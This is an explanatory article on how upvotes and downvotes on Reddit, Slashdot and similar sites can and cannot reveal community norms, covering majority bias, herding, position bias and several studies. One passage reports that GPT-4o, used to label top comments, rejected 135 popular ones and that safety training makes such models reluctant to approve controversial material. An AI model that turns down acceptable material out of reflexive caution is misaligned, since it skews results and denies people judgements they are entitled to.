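# Using upvotes to judge what an online community approves of: majority bias, herding and ways to correct them

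## What votes do in an online community

An upvote is a click that marks a post or comment as welcome, and a downvote marks it as unwelcome. Many online communities let any registered member cast both. Much of the research concerns Reddit, a discussion site made up of more than a million member-run communities called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". *Deciding to Delete Posts on Reddit* (Vargo, Hopp and Masullo, 2024) explains that the site scores an item by subtracting its downvotes from its upvotes, so 30 upvotes and 10 downvotes make a score of 20. Each member's profile also shows their karma, a running total of the votes their posts and comments have received.

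People who want to know what a community approves of often use scores, which are plentiful and easy to collect. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of what earns praise on Reddit, uses score as its broad measure of community approval because every subreddit has voting. Score here is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. The study treats votes as a reaction, not a guarantee that a post is accurate or good. According to *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024), some moderators doubt that upvotes are a reliable sign of quality in communities that prize expert answers, such as r/AskHistorians. How well votes reflect a community's norms depends on what the votes do on the site and what voters mean by them.

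### Order, visibility and reputation

Votes do three things. First, they set the order in which people see items. On Reddit, according to *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017), score is the main factor in ranking items posted at about the same time, though the site varies the order slightly to make manipulation harder.

Votes also hide what voters dislike. Slashdot, a technology news site, was already doing this in the 1990s. In *Slashdot Moderation*, the site's founder Rob Malda, writing as CmdrTaco (1999), described a system that scored every comment from −1 to 5. Each reader chose a threshold, and the site hid comments below it from that reader without deleting them.

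Votes also give authors a reputation, which often brings privileges. According to Stack Overflow's *The Value of Downvoting, or, How Hacker News Gets It Wrong* (2009), an upvote on that question-and-answer site for programmers gave the author 10 points, a downvote took away 2, and a member needed 100 points to cast downvotes. KQED's *Reddit's Set to Go Public. Here's What You Should Know* reported in 2024 that Reddit would use karma, its reputation score, to sort members into six priority tiers for buying shares in the company.

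People can cast votes for the sake of their effects. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019), an interview study, describes experienced Reddit users as upvoting what they want to see more of and downvoting what they would rather not see. Such votes reflect what users want on their own page, and only loosely what they think the community should accept. People can also use downvotes to harm other users. People interviewed for *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), a study of gun debates on Reddit, feared mass downvoting by outsiders, which would lower their site-wide karma.

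### From appointed moderators to open voting

Slashdot adopted this kind of voting because it had too few people to moderate its comments. At first its authors deleted annoying comments themselves. When the site grew too big for that, CmdrTaco picked about 25 people who could add points to a comment or take them away. Once thousands of comments were arriving each day, he added 400 more moderators, chosen from members whose comments the 25 had rated highly, so the taste of the first group shaped who would judge next. In March 1999 a notice on Slashdot warned readers that some of the 400 would abuse the trust, and several dozen soon lost their access. By September of that year almost any regular, logged-in reader could get a turn, with five points to use in three days and various checks on how they used them.

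Later sites let users vote without being appointed. The investor Paul Graham founded Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers, in February 2007. In *What I've Learned from Hacker News*, Graham (2009) described Digg as Slashdot "with voting instead of editors", though he suspected that human editors had in practice chosen many of Digg's top stories. He traced Reddit, which opened in 2005, to the popular page of the bookmarking site Delicious, with votes in place of bookmarks. Stack Overflow followed in 2008 and became the first site of the Stack Exchange network.

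Votes determine what gets seen, so they do some of the work that moderators would otherwise do by deleting posts. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) calls this "distributed social moderation", in which members decide together, by voting, how much they will tolerate. CmdrTaco answered the charge of censorship in a similar way, saying that "the masses are doing this for themselves (in theory anyway)". On Reddit, votes are only one layer of moderation. Reddit (2023), in a filing with the state of California, describes a "layered, community-driven approach" in which volunteer moderators set and enforce rules for their own subreddits in addition to a site-wide policy. TechRadar's *How Reddit turned its millions of users into a content moderation army* calls members' votes the most primitive of these layers and cautions that popular posts are not always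 appropriate.

### Rules, norms and values

Written rules, where they exist, are the easiest part of a community's standards to find. In *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) read 1,000 subreddits drawn from the 10,000 most active and found rules in 523 of them. When they ran a text classifier over 100,000 subreddits, they found rules in only about a quarter, probably because the larger set included many barely active communities.

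People in online communities largely follow norms, which are shared expectations about what is acceptable or welcome, whether or not anyone has written them down. Newcomers learn these norms by reading, from moderators, and from the votes and replies their own comments receive. A community's values are what its members reward. A comment on a history forum can break no norm and still earn no upvotes, while a well-sourced answer about Roman drains collects hundreds. A low score may therefore mean that a comment broke a norm, or only that it didn't interest members.

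Some norms are also shared more widely than others, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues measured this using comments that moderators removed. They collected public Reddit comments as they were posted between May 2016 and March 2017, then checked 24 hours later which ones moderators had removed. After cleaning, they had 2.8 million removed comments from 100 subreddits. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples, to distinguish removed comments from those left up. They then ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers to estimate whether moderators of other subreddits would have removed it too. They grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree into clusters. Three annotators then read samples of the comments that each cluster would remove and named the norm those comments broke.

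The result was 8 norms that hold across nearly all the subreddits, 21 that some clusters share and 15 that belong to single subreddits. Racist and homophobic hate speech, personal attacks and abuse of moderators would have been removed almost everywhere, with at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicting removal. One cluster of 18 subreddits removed comments that only said thanks. Another, of 22 mostly strict forums including r/science and r/AskHistorians, removed jokes and personal opinions. Only r/askscience removed theories remembered from high-school science, and only r/creepyPMs, a support community, removed comments that argued with the original poster.

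Individual predictions in this study are not very reliable. The classifiers averaged 71.4% on F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged comments that moderators had removed with the share of removed comments that the classifier flagged. The annotators could not name 32 of the 100 topics they examined, and a record of removals can't reveal norms that nobody breaks. The broad finding that some norms are site-wide and others purely local depends less on any one prediction, so it is easier to trust.

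More importantly, removals record what moderators do, which members may not agree with. Moderators sometimes disagree with each other too. *The Gray Area* (2026), which studied these disputes across 3.7 million comments in 24 subreddits, found usable reasons on record for only 594,000 of the comments.

The main argument for using votes to study norms is that they come from many more people than removals do and also cover the comments that moderators leave up. But votes are just as specific to one community as removals are. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) points out that a downvote shows that one particular subreddit thinks poorly of a comment, while another might see nothing wrong with it. For example, the reception of a polite "thank you" depends on where it is posted.

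### What one click can mean

Reddit tries to define what a downvote means in its guidelines on good manners, known as reddiquette. Under these guidelines, quoted in *Linguistic Characterization of Divisive Topics Online* (2021), members should not "downvote an otherwise acceptable post because you do not personally like it." Slashdot gave its moderators the same instruction in 1999 and also told them not to mark a comment up because they agreed with it. Codidact, a question-and-answer platform, tells members of its religion communities not to upvote a post merely because it comes from the "right" denomination.

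Sites keep repeating the instruction, which suggests that many users don't follow it. According to the 2021 paper, only some Reddit users do. Around 2009, Graham (posting as pg) recalled on Hacker News that members there had always used downvotes to express disagreement.

The subreddit r/unpopularopinion asks members to upvote opinions for being unpopular, whether or not they agree with them. One interviewee in *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* knew this rule but still tended to upvote opinions he agreed with and downvote those he did not. Many others may never have learned of the rule, since the reminder did not appear in Reddit's mobile app or its redesigned pages, and people from outside the subreddit could also vote. The handful of interviews cannot establish how common such voting is, but they show that some people vote by other criteria even when a community clearly states what its votes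 are for.

A vote can express things other than agreement. One reader might upvote a pun under a serious news story because it is funny, another because it is well made, and a third because it mocks a politician they dislike. A fourth might downvote it because jokes do not belong in that subreddit. The pun ends up with a score of 2, although only the downvote is plainly about a norm.

Slashdot dealt with this by making moderators choose a word, such as "Informative" or "Flamebait", to go with each point. Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation* also lists "Overrated", and gives the example of a knock-knock joke that has reached the maximum score of 5, probably because several moderators saw it at nearly the same time. Each may have thought the joke deserved one more point without thinking it deserved a 5. A moderator who then marks it "Overrated" is objecting to the score and may not dislike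 the joke. On a site with plain arrows, that vote looks the same as any other downvote.

Some upvotes involve very little judgment. *She's Reddit* (2018) reports from earlier research that users seem to upvote contributions without reading them. Graham concluded from running Hacker News that on a site that ranks links by votes, the links that are easiest to judge take over unless somebody prevents it. A new theorem takes work to assess, a cartoon takes less, and a rant with a rallying cry for a title takes none. A high vote total may therefore partly reflect how quickly people could make up their minds.

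A lack of votes is also hard to interpret. Stack Overflow argued in 2009 that where members can only upvote, a zero might mean that a post is wrong, dull or mediocre, and nobody can tell which. Downvotes help with this, but published scores don't always reflect them. In the Reddit data that Vargo and colleagues used, a post's score never falls below zero, so a post that members ignored and one that they heavily downvoted can have the same score.

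A downvote probably signals stronger feeling when the voter loses something by casting it, so it is unwise to compare raw totals between sites. Stack Overflow deducted a point of reputation from the voter for each downvote, and by March 2009 its members had cast 1,251,020 upvotes and 122,141 downvotes. The company took the ten-to-one ratio as a sign that its design worked. The ratio is at least evidence of restraint, but it does not show whether members saved their downvotes for wrong answers or for people who annoyed them.

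### Majority bias, herding and position bias

Even if all voters on a forum answered the same question, the total could mislead. Three faults matter most, and they need different remedies.

Majority bias is the tendency of a vote total to reflect the larger or more active group, even when everyone votes independently. If 70 meat-eaters and 30 vegetarians choose Friday's office lunch by secret ballot, and each votes for their own preference, the vegetarian dish loses by 40 votes every week. Adding voters in the same proportions does not correct this bias. If a share *p* of *n* voters votes for an item and the rest vote against it, the score is *n*(2*p* − 1), so with ten times as many voters, a loss of 40 becomes a loss of 400. Unequal activity also skews the total. If two groups are the same size but one votes three times as often, that group casts three quarters of the votes.

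Herding is voting that changes because people have seen how others voted. In a meeting that decides by show of hands, some people glance around before raising theirs. Herding can lead people to add votes or to withhold them. pg noticed that Hacker News members seemed to refrain from downvoting a comment they disagreed with once its score was low enough, so the final score understated how many people disagreed.

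Position bias is the tendency of items to get more votes when they appear where more people see them. CmdrTaco's guide advises people who want karma to post early, since a moderator has to scroll to the far end of a long list to find a late comment. This bias can occur even if voters don't influence one another's opinions, because a late comment that all its readers think is excellent may still have few readers to vote for it.

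On a ranked page, herding and position bias tend to reinforce each other, because a high score moves an item up to where more people see both the item and its score. They still need separate corrections. Hiding scores until a member has voted addresses herding but doesn't help a comment at the bottom of the page, which needs a shuffled order or a correction for how many people saw it. Neither step corrects majority bias, so the vegetarians who want curry would still be outvoted. Correcting that requires counting the two groups separately, or ranking a dish both groups like above one that only the larger group loves. Separate counts don't correct for any copying within each group. Removing the influence of early votes from a score recovers what the voters think for themselves, but most of those voters may still belong to one group.

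## Building a measure of norms from votes

Researchers use the scores of individual comments to infer norms, which cover whole classes of comments, such as jokes under serious questions. They usually sort comments by score, look for what the high-scoring ones share, and conclude that the community approves of it. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to 80 popular subreddits. The method is simple, but different choices at nearly every step could have changed the results.

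### From scores to named values

The researchers started with 100 subreddits that earlier work on comment removals had covered. They took comments from two periods, May 2016 to February 2017 (their "2016" sample) and the whole of 2022, and then worked as follows:

1. They threw out comments that moderators had removed, comments that authors had deleted, comments from closed accounts, and anything written by moderators or known bots.
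2. Within each subreddit, they called a comment "high" if its score was above the 95th percentile, so that it beat about 95% of the comments there, and "low" if it was below the 70th. They picked these cut-offs from a plot, on which scores barely rise up to the 70th percentile and climb steeply from the 95th.
3. For each period they drew 100 high comments at random from every subreddit, each paired with the comment it replied to. Twenty subreddits dropped out because Reddit had banned them or because they had too few such pairs. The other 80 supplied 16,000 comments.
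4. They gave each pair to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, along with a description of the subreddit. The instructions told GPT-4o that the comment had received many upvotes and asked for one to three traits that might explain why. It could also answer "N/A" if the comment should have been downvoted.
5. The answers contained 249 different keywords for 2016 and 393 for 2022. A program grouped keywords with similar meanings, and the researchers tidied the groups by hand. They ended up with 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022, counting "N/A" as one value each time.

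To check the labels, two people read 160 of the 2022 comments and found, on average, 77% of the values GPT-4o had named. They disagreed most about "relatable", which is a problem because it was one of the most common values. A second model, Gemma 3, produced very similar lists, so the results do not depend on GPT-4o alone.

### What the top comments had in common

Humour appeared among the top comments of all 80 subreddits in 2016 and of all but r/legaladvice in 2022. Relatability appeared in 77 subreddits in 2016 and 75 in 2022. GPT-4o labelled about half of the 2016 comments and about a third of the 2022 comments humorous, and nearly half of the comments in each sample relatable. Most values were far less widespread, with more than 45 of them appearing in 20 subreddits or fewer in each period. Resilience, for instance, appeared in seven subreddits in 2022, including r/UpliftingNews and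 the college football forum r/CFB.

These lists describe what top comments contain, but they can't show what voters reward, because GPT-4o was never given the low-scoring comments. If half of all comments in a subreddit are jokes, about half of the top comments will be jokes even if voters don't care about humour. GPT-4o also had the information that each comment had done well, and almost any success can be explained after the fact.

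Goyal and colleagues used the low-scoring comments only in a second test, of whether kindness predicts a high score. For each subreddit and period, they sampled up to 2,500 high-scoring and 2,500 low-scoring comments. They used existing classifiers to rate each comment for supportiveness, agreement and politeness, and merged the three ratings into a single measure of "prosociality". They then calculated an odds ratio for each subreddit, which is above 1 if more prosocial comments were more likely to be in the high-scoring group and below 1 if they were less likely to be.

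Among the subreddits with a statistically significant result, the ratio was below 1 in 76.3% of cases in 2016 and in 82% in 2022. In most of these communities, supportive, agreeable and polite comments tended to score lower. But the ratio was above 5 in r/aww, r/pokemongo and r/science in 2016, and in r/photoshopbattles in 2022.

Yet GPT-4o also extracted prosociality as a value in 56 subreddits in 2016 and 49 in 2022. Both results can be true because some kind comments reach the top almost everywhere, but in many subreddits kind comments may be even more common further down. Someone who saw only the extracted values would wrongly conclude that many of these communities reward kindness.

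The study found that existing prosociality measures miss 82% of the extracted values on average, but this mainly shows that people upvote many things besides kindness. The researchers counted a value as captured if at least 25% of the comments showing it had a prosociality score more than one standard deviation above average. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 16% of all comments score that high, so a value unrelated to kindness would almost automatically count as missed.

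### Popular comments that the model rejected

GPT-4o answered "N/A" for 135 of the 16,000 comments, meaning it would have downvoted a comment the community had voted into its top 5%. The researchers sorted its explanations and found that the most common reason was offensive or derogatory language, with 58 comments. Another 25 were personal attacks or harassment, 18 were off-topic and 15 showed little effort. The remaining 19 handled a sensitive topic badly or made a divisive statement.

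Some communities evidently upvote abuse, so a high score doesn't guarantee civil behaviour. But the 135 cases are disagreements between voters and a language model, and the model's judgements aren't neutral. Goyal and colleagues note that safety training also makes such models reluctant to approve of controversial material. Some of the rejected comments were dark humour or political opinions, which their communities may have considered acceptable.

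The number is also a poor estimate of how often communities reward abuse. It is probably too low, because GPT-4o had been told that every comment was popular and moderators had already removed many of the worst ones. Of the 135 comments, 122 came from 2016 and only 13 from 2022. Voters may have become less tolerant, or moderators may have become quicker to remove offensive comments before anyone could sample them, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

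### What each choice costs

Using percentiles within each subreddit accounts for differences in size. In March 2025, r/funny had 66.6 million subscribers and r/AskTrumpSupporters about 96,000. With a single cut-off of, say, 500 points, r/funny would supply many "high" comments and the smaller forum hardly any. However, percentiles discard the strength of the approval. Every subreddit has a top 5%, and in a quiet one a comment may get there with only a few votes.

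Percentiles across a whole subreddit also ignore the size of the audience. A dull comment under a post that reached the front page can outscore an excellent one that fifty people saw. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, reduced this problem by comparing comments on the same post. They took ten posts with very uneven comment scores from each of five subreddits about recovery from opioid use. From each post they picked the highest- and lowest-scored suitable comments, making sure the two were written at around the same time. Coders with experience in substance use research then worked out why one had done better. The comparison is much fairer, but it covers only 100 comments, and the coders knew which comment had scored higher.

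Net score also hides disagreement. A comment with 10 upvotes and no downvotes has the same score as one with 510 upvotes and 500 downvotes. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed contested comments for this reason. *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019) instead uses the percentage of votes that are upvotes, which Reddit estimates for each post. In principle, one can calculate the total number of votes from a post's score *s* and its share of upvotes *p*, using the formula *s*/(2*p* − 1). For example, a post with a score of 20 and 75% upvotes has 40 votes.

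This works badly for posts with nearly even votes, where it matters most. If a post has a score of 20 and 51% upvotes, the formula gives 1,000 votes, but at 52% it gives only 500. Reddit's estimate also changes from one request to the next. The 2019 study queried it ten times per post and discarded posts whose estimates varied by more than 5%. The percentage is therefore useful for flagging a split reaction but not for counting the people on each side.

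Leaving out removed comments may be the most limiting choice. Goyal and colleagues had good reasons for it, since in many cases they had no text to analyse, and they wanted to respect users who had deleted their comments. But as a result, the sample contains no popular comments that moderators rejected, which are the clearest cases of disagreement between voters and moderators.

It also makes one of the study's conclusions doubtful. Both r/science and r/legaladvice have rules against personal anecdotes, and GPT-4o did not extract the value "personal" from either. The researchers take this as a sign that a community's guidelines affect what its members reward. But if moderators delete anecdotes, none will appear among the top comments, however much readers enjoyed them.

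Researchers who want to include removed comments have to save them before moderators act. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) reports collecting 263,657 removed posts and comments from 100 subreddits this way, through a data service that has since gone offline. Even when the text is saved, the scores are hard to compare, because a comment removed after ten minutes has had only ten minutes to collect votes.

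Finally, GPT-4o saw a description of each subreddit but not its rules. On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Goyal and colleagues' examples of prosocial behaviour include a comment from there in which someone thanks another member for their perspective and adds a delta symbol. But the subreddit's rules tell members to award a delta, with an explanation, whenever someone changes their view (reproduced in Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023, *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*). Voters may have liked the comment's courtesy or seeing the subreddit work as intended.

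Without the rules, a study like this can't show that members value rule-following. The values the researchers extracted matched 11 of the 29 kinds of value that Reddit users had named in an earlier survey, and adherence to norms was among those missing.

### Isolating a single trait

*The Language of Approval*, by three of the same researchers, compares high-scoring posts with low-scoring ones from the start. It uses 11 million posts from 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. A post counted as high-scoring if its score was in the top quarter for its subreddit that month. The researchers compared these posts with ones from the bottom half that appeared in the same subreddit on the same day.

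Well-known authors get more votes whatever they write, so the researchers also used each author's recent scores, posting rate, removals and account age to estimate how likely a post was to do well regardless of its wording. They then compared posts with similar chances. Posts that invited a broad discussion had about 43% higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help. An increase of one standard deviation in readability raised the odds by about 40%, while a similar increase in the share of sentences that were questions lowered them by almost 30%. Toxic language lowered the odds by only about 5%. New accounts started with odds about 6% lower than those of established members.

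The researchers present these as causal effects, assuming that nothing they didn't measure influences both a post's wording and its score. They say nobody can test this assumption. Images are an obvious worry, because the study analysed only text. Someone who posts a spectacular photo may well add a short, clear caption, and the researchers would then attribute the photo's effect on the score to the caption.

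The study also measured how well wording predicts success. Models trained on a single subreddit had an average AUC of 0.726, which means they would rank a high-scoring post above a low-scoring one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single model for all 100 subreddits reached 0.654, and prosociality alone reached 0.573. Wording helps predict a post's score, partly in ways that differ between subreddits, but much of the score depends on something else.

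Neither study can show how much of a trait a community wants. A community might approve of a little sarcasm but not a lot. *ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with the return potential model from 1960s social science. The model plots others' approval against how strongly people show a behaviour, and the curve peaks at the amount the community likes best.

To draw such curves, the researchers used comments from 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance. They had a language model rewrite each comment at five strengths of one trait, such as formality, while keeping the content the same. A second model measured how much the trait had changed. A third, trained separately on each subreddit's past scores, predicted how many points each version would get. In the paper's example, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises the formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted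 score from 2 to 5, so the researchers attribute the three extra points to formality.

In the politics subreddits, predicted approval was about the same for formal and neutral comments and fell steeply as comments became more casual. The curves for r/askscience peaked at serious, supportive comments, which fits its ban on jokes. Its parody, r/shittyaskscience, showed a weaker preference for supportive comments.

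Nobody voted on the rewritten comments, so the accuracy of these curves depends on the predictions behind them. On pairs of real comments, the third model identified the higher-scoring one 73.9% of the time. The rewrites are probably harder to rank, because they do not always sound like the community. People familiar with the subreddits judged 71.3% of the rewrites suitable to post, compared with 91% of the originals. The model also learned from ordinary scores, so any majority bias or herding in those scores carries over into its predictions.

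Still, *ValueScope* may help explain the odd result about kindness. All 13 communities preferred supportive comments to toxic ones when the content stayed the same. But in real threads, a supportive comment is often just "Great post, thanks!", which gives other readers little reason to upvote it. Voters could prefer the kinder of two equally useful answers and still give most of their upvotes to comments that aren't especially kind.

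### When votes, rules and removals disagree

Votes have practical advantages as a measure of norms. Goyal and colleagues processed all 16,000 comments for about 50 dollars. Because voting is free, votes are also far more common than the paid awards that Reddit offered in 2020. Votes reflect each community's own tastes, including habits that nobody would think to write down. Moderators also upvote the kinds of comment they want to encourage, and receiving upvotes seems to affect what people post later.

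Votes can conflict with other evidence of a community's norms. *The Language of Approval* describes a "policy-practice gap" between what communities put in their rules and what their members reward. The paper examined the rules of five subreddits, including r/worldnews and r/DnD. These rules mostly covered eligibility, formatting and civility. They included almost nothing about features that raised scores, such as precise numbers, comparisons or explanations of causes.

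Five subreddits is a very small sample, and the researchers chose them because their models worked best there. But rules elsewhere seem to have a similar focus. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) traces subreddit rules from 2011 to 2023. In its largest group of 634 communities, the rules focused mainly on basic civility and rarely moved far from it.

Votes and written rules can differ without conflicting, because rules mostly tell people what to avoid, while votes show what readers enjoyed among the things that remain. A cookery forum can ban insults and reward good photographs without contradicting itself. The findings of Mittal and colleagues are consistent with this. In the opioid recovery subreddits, both the votes and the written rules discouraged telling others what dose to take and using stigmatising language. The votes also favoured things that no rule required, such as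 sharing one's own experience and offering hope. But the coders found no sign of the rule protecting people's anonymity in the votes they examined, so someone who relied on votes alone would have missed one of the most important norms of a support group.

Removals are an unreliable guide to what a community won't accept because they depend heavily on moderators' tools. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) reports that the average number of removed comments per subreddit was close to zero before 2015, jumped to 197 that year and later peaked at 845. The amount people posted showed no such jump. A measure of norms based on removals would show Reddit suddenly becoming strict in 2015, but the likely cause is that moderators gained better tools, above all AutoModerator, a bot that removes comments according to preset instructions.

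Bots also make mistakes. They were involved in 46% of the moderation disputes in *The Gray Area*, and when a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time. Human moderators often put such comments back. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* reports that the subreddit's moderators keep the bot's instructions secret so that trolls can't get around them, and that members are often baffled when the bot deletes legitimate posts.

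Researchers can try to infer such hidden criteria from the removals themselves. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that place names such as "Utah" were unusually strong signs that a comment had been removed from r/Games, a forum about video games. The likely reason is strict enforcement of a ban on off-topic comments, so the finding is not evidence that members dislike those places.

The best evidence on how rules, removals and members' views fit together comes from Koshy and colleagues, who surveyed 798 users of r/changemyview. The users supported the written rules, and for four of the five, more than 70% rated their support at least 4 out of 5. Before the survey showed them the rules, they read several real comments that someone had reported and said whether they would remove each one. The correlation between their opinions and the moderators' actual decisions ranged from only 0.14 to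 0.45, depending on the rule, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Users did only slightly better when asked to predict the moderators' decisions, and they underestimated how often moderators removed comments.

The survey used reported comments, which are the disputed ones, so agreement across the whole subreddit is probably higher. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited completed it, and only one of the 20 subreddits the researchers approached agreed to take part. The survey still shows that people can back a rule and object to how moderators apply it.

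Something similar probably happens with votes. A reader can laugh at a joke in r/science, upvote it, and still be glad that the forum bans jokes. A high score therefore doesn't show that members reject the rule a comment broke, and a removal doesn't prove that they disliked the comment. A written rule that members support is the best evidence of what they consider acceptable. Votes are better evidence of what they welcome within those limits. Removals show what a person can get away with posting, which depends on the moderators and their bots as much as on the members.

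None of the three settles the matter if nobody knows whether members support the rule. Suppose moderators of a history forum delete a joke that had 900 upvotes. The voters may want the rule gone, they may just have found the joke funny, or they may have been visitors who had never read the rules. Finding out requires asking regular members whether such jokes belong there, without telling them how many upvotes this one got.

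## Checking whose approval the score counts

The regular members of a forum may disagree about what belongs there, and a score reduces their disagreement to a single number. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, 600 in group A and 400 in group B. The groups might be fans of two rival teams. Everyone reads every comment and votes on it without seeing any scores, which rules out herding and position bias. Three comments could then do as follows:

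| Who likes the comment | Upvotes | Downvotes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in A, nobody in B | 600 | 400 | +200 |
| Everyone in B, nobody in A | 400 | 600 | −200 |
| 55% of each group | 550 | 450 | +100 |

Only the third comment has the support of most people in both groups, but it ranks below a comment that everyone in B rejects. To beat +200, it would need the support of more than 60% of each group.

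If members post in proportion to their numbers and always vote with their group, then of every 100 comments, 60 come from A and score +200, while 40 come from B and score −200. With 60% of the members, A gets every top place. It would still get every top place with 510 members against 490, although the scores would be only +20 and −20. A study of only the top 5% of comments, like the one by Goyal and colleagues, would include none from B.

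Real voters don't always side with their own group, but that may not help B much. If one member in ten votes with the other group, A's comments score +160 and B's score −160, so the order stays the same. B's comments reach the top only when an unusually large number of people in A like them. Those comments are a poor guide to what B thinks, because A's votes largely decided which ones rose.

### Who votes

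On real sites, most people who could vote don't. Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, estimated that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they see, though this was a rough guess that their own data did not directly show.

Low turnout would do little harm if voters were a random sample. With 250 randomly chosen voters, the share of visitors who like something could be estimated to within about six percentage points. But people choose whether to vote, and one group may be more likely to vote than another. If 5% of A and 10% of B vote in the example, A casts 30 votes and B casts 40, so the comment that only A likes falls from +200 to −10. Whenever B's turnout is more than one and a half times A's, B outvotes A, and the top comments would reflect the smaller group's preferences.

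For *Consumers and Curators* (2017), Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger used a browser extension to record what 309 registered Reddit users did on the site for a year. About half of them voted in fewer than 1% of their recorded interactions, which included clicks and page loads. Voting made up about the same share of activity for heavy users as for others, so heavy users cast more votes and had more say in the scores. The participants were logged-in volunteers, so they were probably more involved than the average visitor.

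They also rated 73% of the 41,540 posts they voted on without first opening the content or the comments. Nearly a third of the voters opened fewer than one in five posts before voting, and only 17% opened at least four in five. People who voted often were no more likely to skip the content than people who voted rarely.

That figure is less worrying for some posts than for others. r/unpopularopinion requires members to put the whole opinion in the title, so a reader there can judge the claim, if not the argument, without clicking. Someone who upvotes a news article without opening it is approving its headline. The figure also excludes votes on comments, which readers can usually see in full. These users cast more than four times as many votes on comments as on posts.

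There is much less evidence on whether voters and non-voters hold different opinions. The browser logs show how people voted but not what they believed. Some communities survey their members, and *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* reports one such survey, in which 76.7% of respondents were male, 70.8% were White and about three quarters were under 25. If voters had the same make-up, a post that every man upvoted and everyone else downvoted would score +534 for every 1,000 votes. But the people who answer surveys may not be the ones who vote.

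Members' impressions of their community can differ, so they can't replace a count. One person interviewed for the same study thought r/unpopularopinion consisted mostly of "gamerbros" who repeat what they hear on YouTube. Another thought many of the posts expressed the conservative views of older generations.

### What dissent costs

Everyone interviewed acknowledged that popular opinions sometimes reach the front page of r/unpopularopinion, even though its rules ask people to upvote unpopular ones. A moderator said these are often opinions that young white men in the subreddit share but society at large does not. A regular member similarly said that people upvote views they hold themselves and believe the rest of the world rejects. Members can therefore upvote opinions that are unpopular elsewhere while downvoting those that are unpopular within the subreddit.

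Some members do follow the rule. One of them upvotes well-written opinions even when disagreeing with them, and had defended China while the subreddit was full of criticism of it. Moderators can't enforce the rule because they can't see who voted for what. The study has no vote counts by group either, and it lists other reasons an unpopular opinion might fail, including bad timing, poor writing and an obscure topic. Its evidence that minority views lose out is plausible but mostly anecdotal.

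Efstratiou (2024), in *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards*, measured the cost of being open to the other side. The study covers four political subreddits, from the far left to the far right, between July 2016 and December 2019. It identified about 43,000 members who had also posted or commented in the debating forum r/changemyview. It then matched them with similar members who had not, using seven features such as how much each person commented and when they started. These were the average scores per comment:

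| Home subreddit | Also active in r/changemyview | Similar members who were not | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/SandersForPresident | 8.42 | 10.21 | 19.2% |
| r/The_Donald | 6.54 | 7.54 | 14.2% |
| r/ChapoTrapHouse | 12.25 | 13.29 | 8.1% |
| r/Conservative | 9.38 | 9.62 | 2.5% |

The percentages use the midpoint between the two averages as their base. Measured against the similar members alone, the largest gap is 17.5%.

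Even that overstates the difference for a typical comment. Geometric means, which are less affected by a few very high scores, reduce the gap to 7.2% in r/SandersForPresident and 5.7% in r/The_Donald. Efstratiou describes all the effects as small, and in r/Conservative the gap was not statistically significant in some of the tests. Most comments by the two kinds of member scored about the same, but the highest scores went to people who stayed out of r/changemyview, so a researcher who samples only top comments would see the largest difference.

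It is less clear that dissent caused the gap. The members who visited r/changemyview shared news from less one-sided sources, so they were probably more moderate. They also tended to write with less hostility and less confidence, and voters may have responded to their tone. The study compares people, not comments that agree or disagree with the community, and Efstratiou warns that a third factor could explain the results.

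The study's selection of members may also hide some of the harm. It counted people as members of a subreddit only if their overall score there was above 1, which excluded anyone the community had mostly voted down. In the paper's terms, the remaining members were receiving fewer rewards rather than punishment. Earlier research cited in the paper comes closer to a direct test. It found that members of a community devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory had started to get lower scores on their dissenting comments before they left.

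People who discuss guns on Reddit describe harsher treatment. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* selected eight subreddits about gun politics, of which six were pro-gun and two were anti-gun. Its researchers interviewed 20 people, half from each side. One pro-gun participant said that somebody who argues with the majority loses more karma the longer the discussion lasts, and persuades nobody. Reddit also collapses a comment once its score falls low enough, so fewer people see the argument.

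The same comment could score +50 in r/progun and −50 in r/guncontrol. The sum of the two scores would mostly depend on which subreddit had more voters, so it would not measure Reddit's opinion of guns.

A lack of downvotes is not good evidence of agreement either. Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* looked at comments that named US presidential candidates. In subreddits devoted to one candidate, 3% of these comments had negative scores, compared with 11% in general political subreddits. The members may have liked the candidate, but as Pew Research Center points out, moderators could also have banned critics or removed their comments before anybody downvoted them. Other critics may have kept quiet.

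### Votes from outside and votes from machines

The voters discussed so far have mostly been community members. On Reddit, though, anyone with an account can vote in most subreddits, and successful posts attract outsiders. When a post from r/unpopularopinion gets enough upvotes, it appears on r/all, a page of popular posts from the whole site, where people vote on it without knowing the subreddit's unusual rule. The highest-scoring posts therefore probably have the most votes from outsiders, which is a problem for anyone who treats top posts as the clearest sign of local norms.

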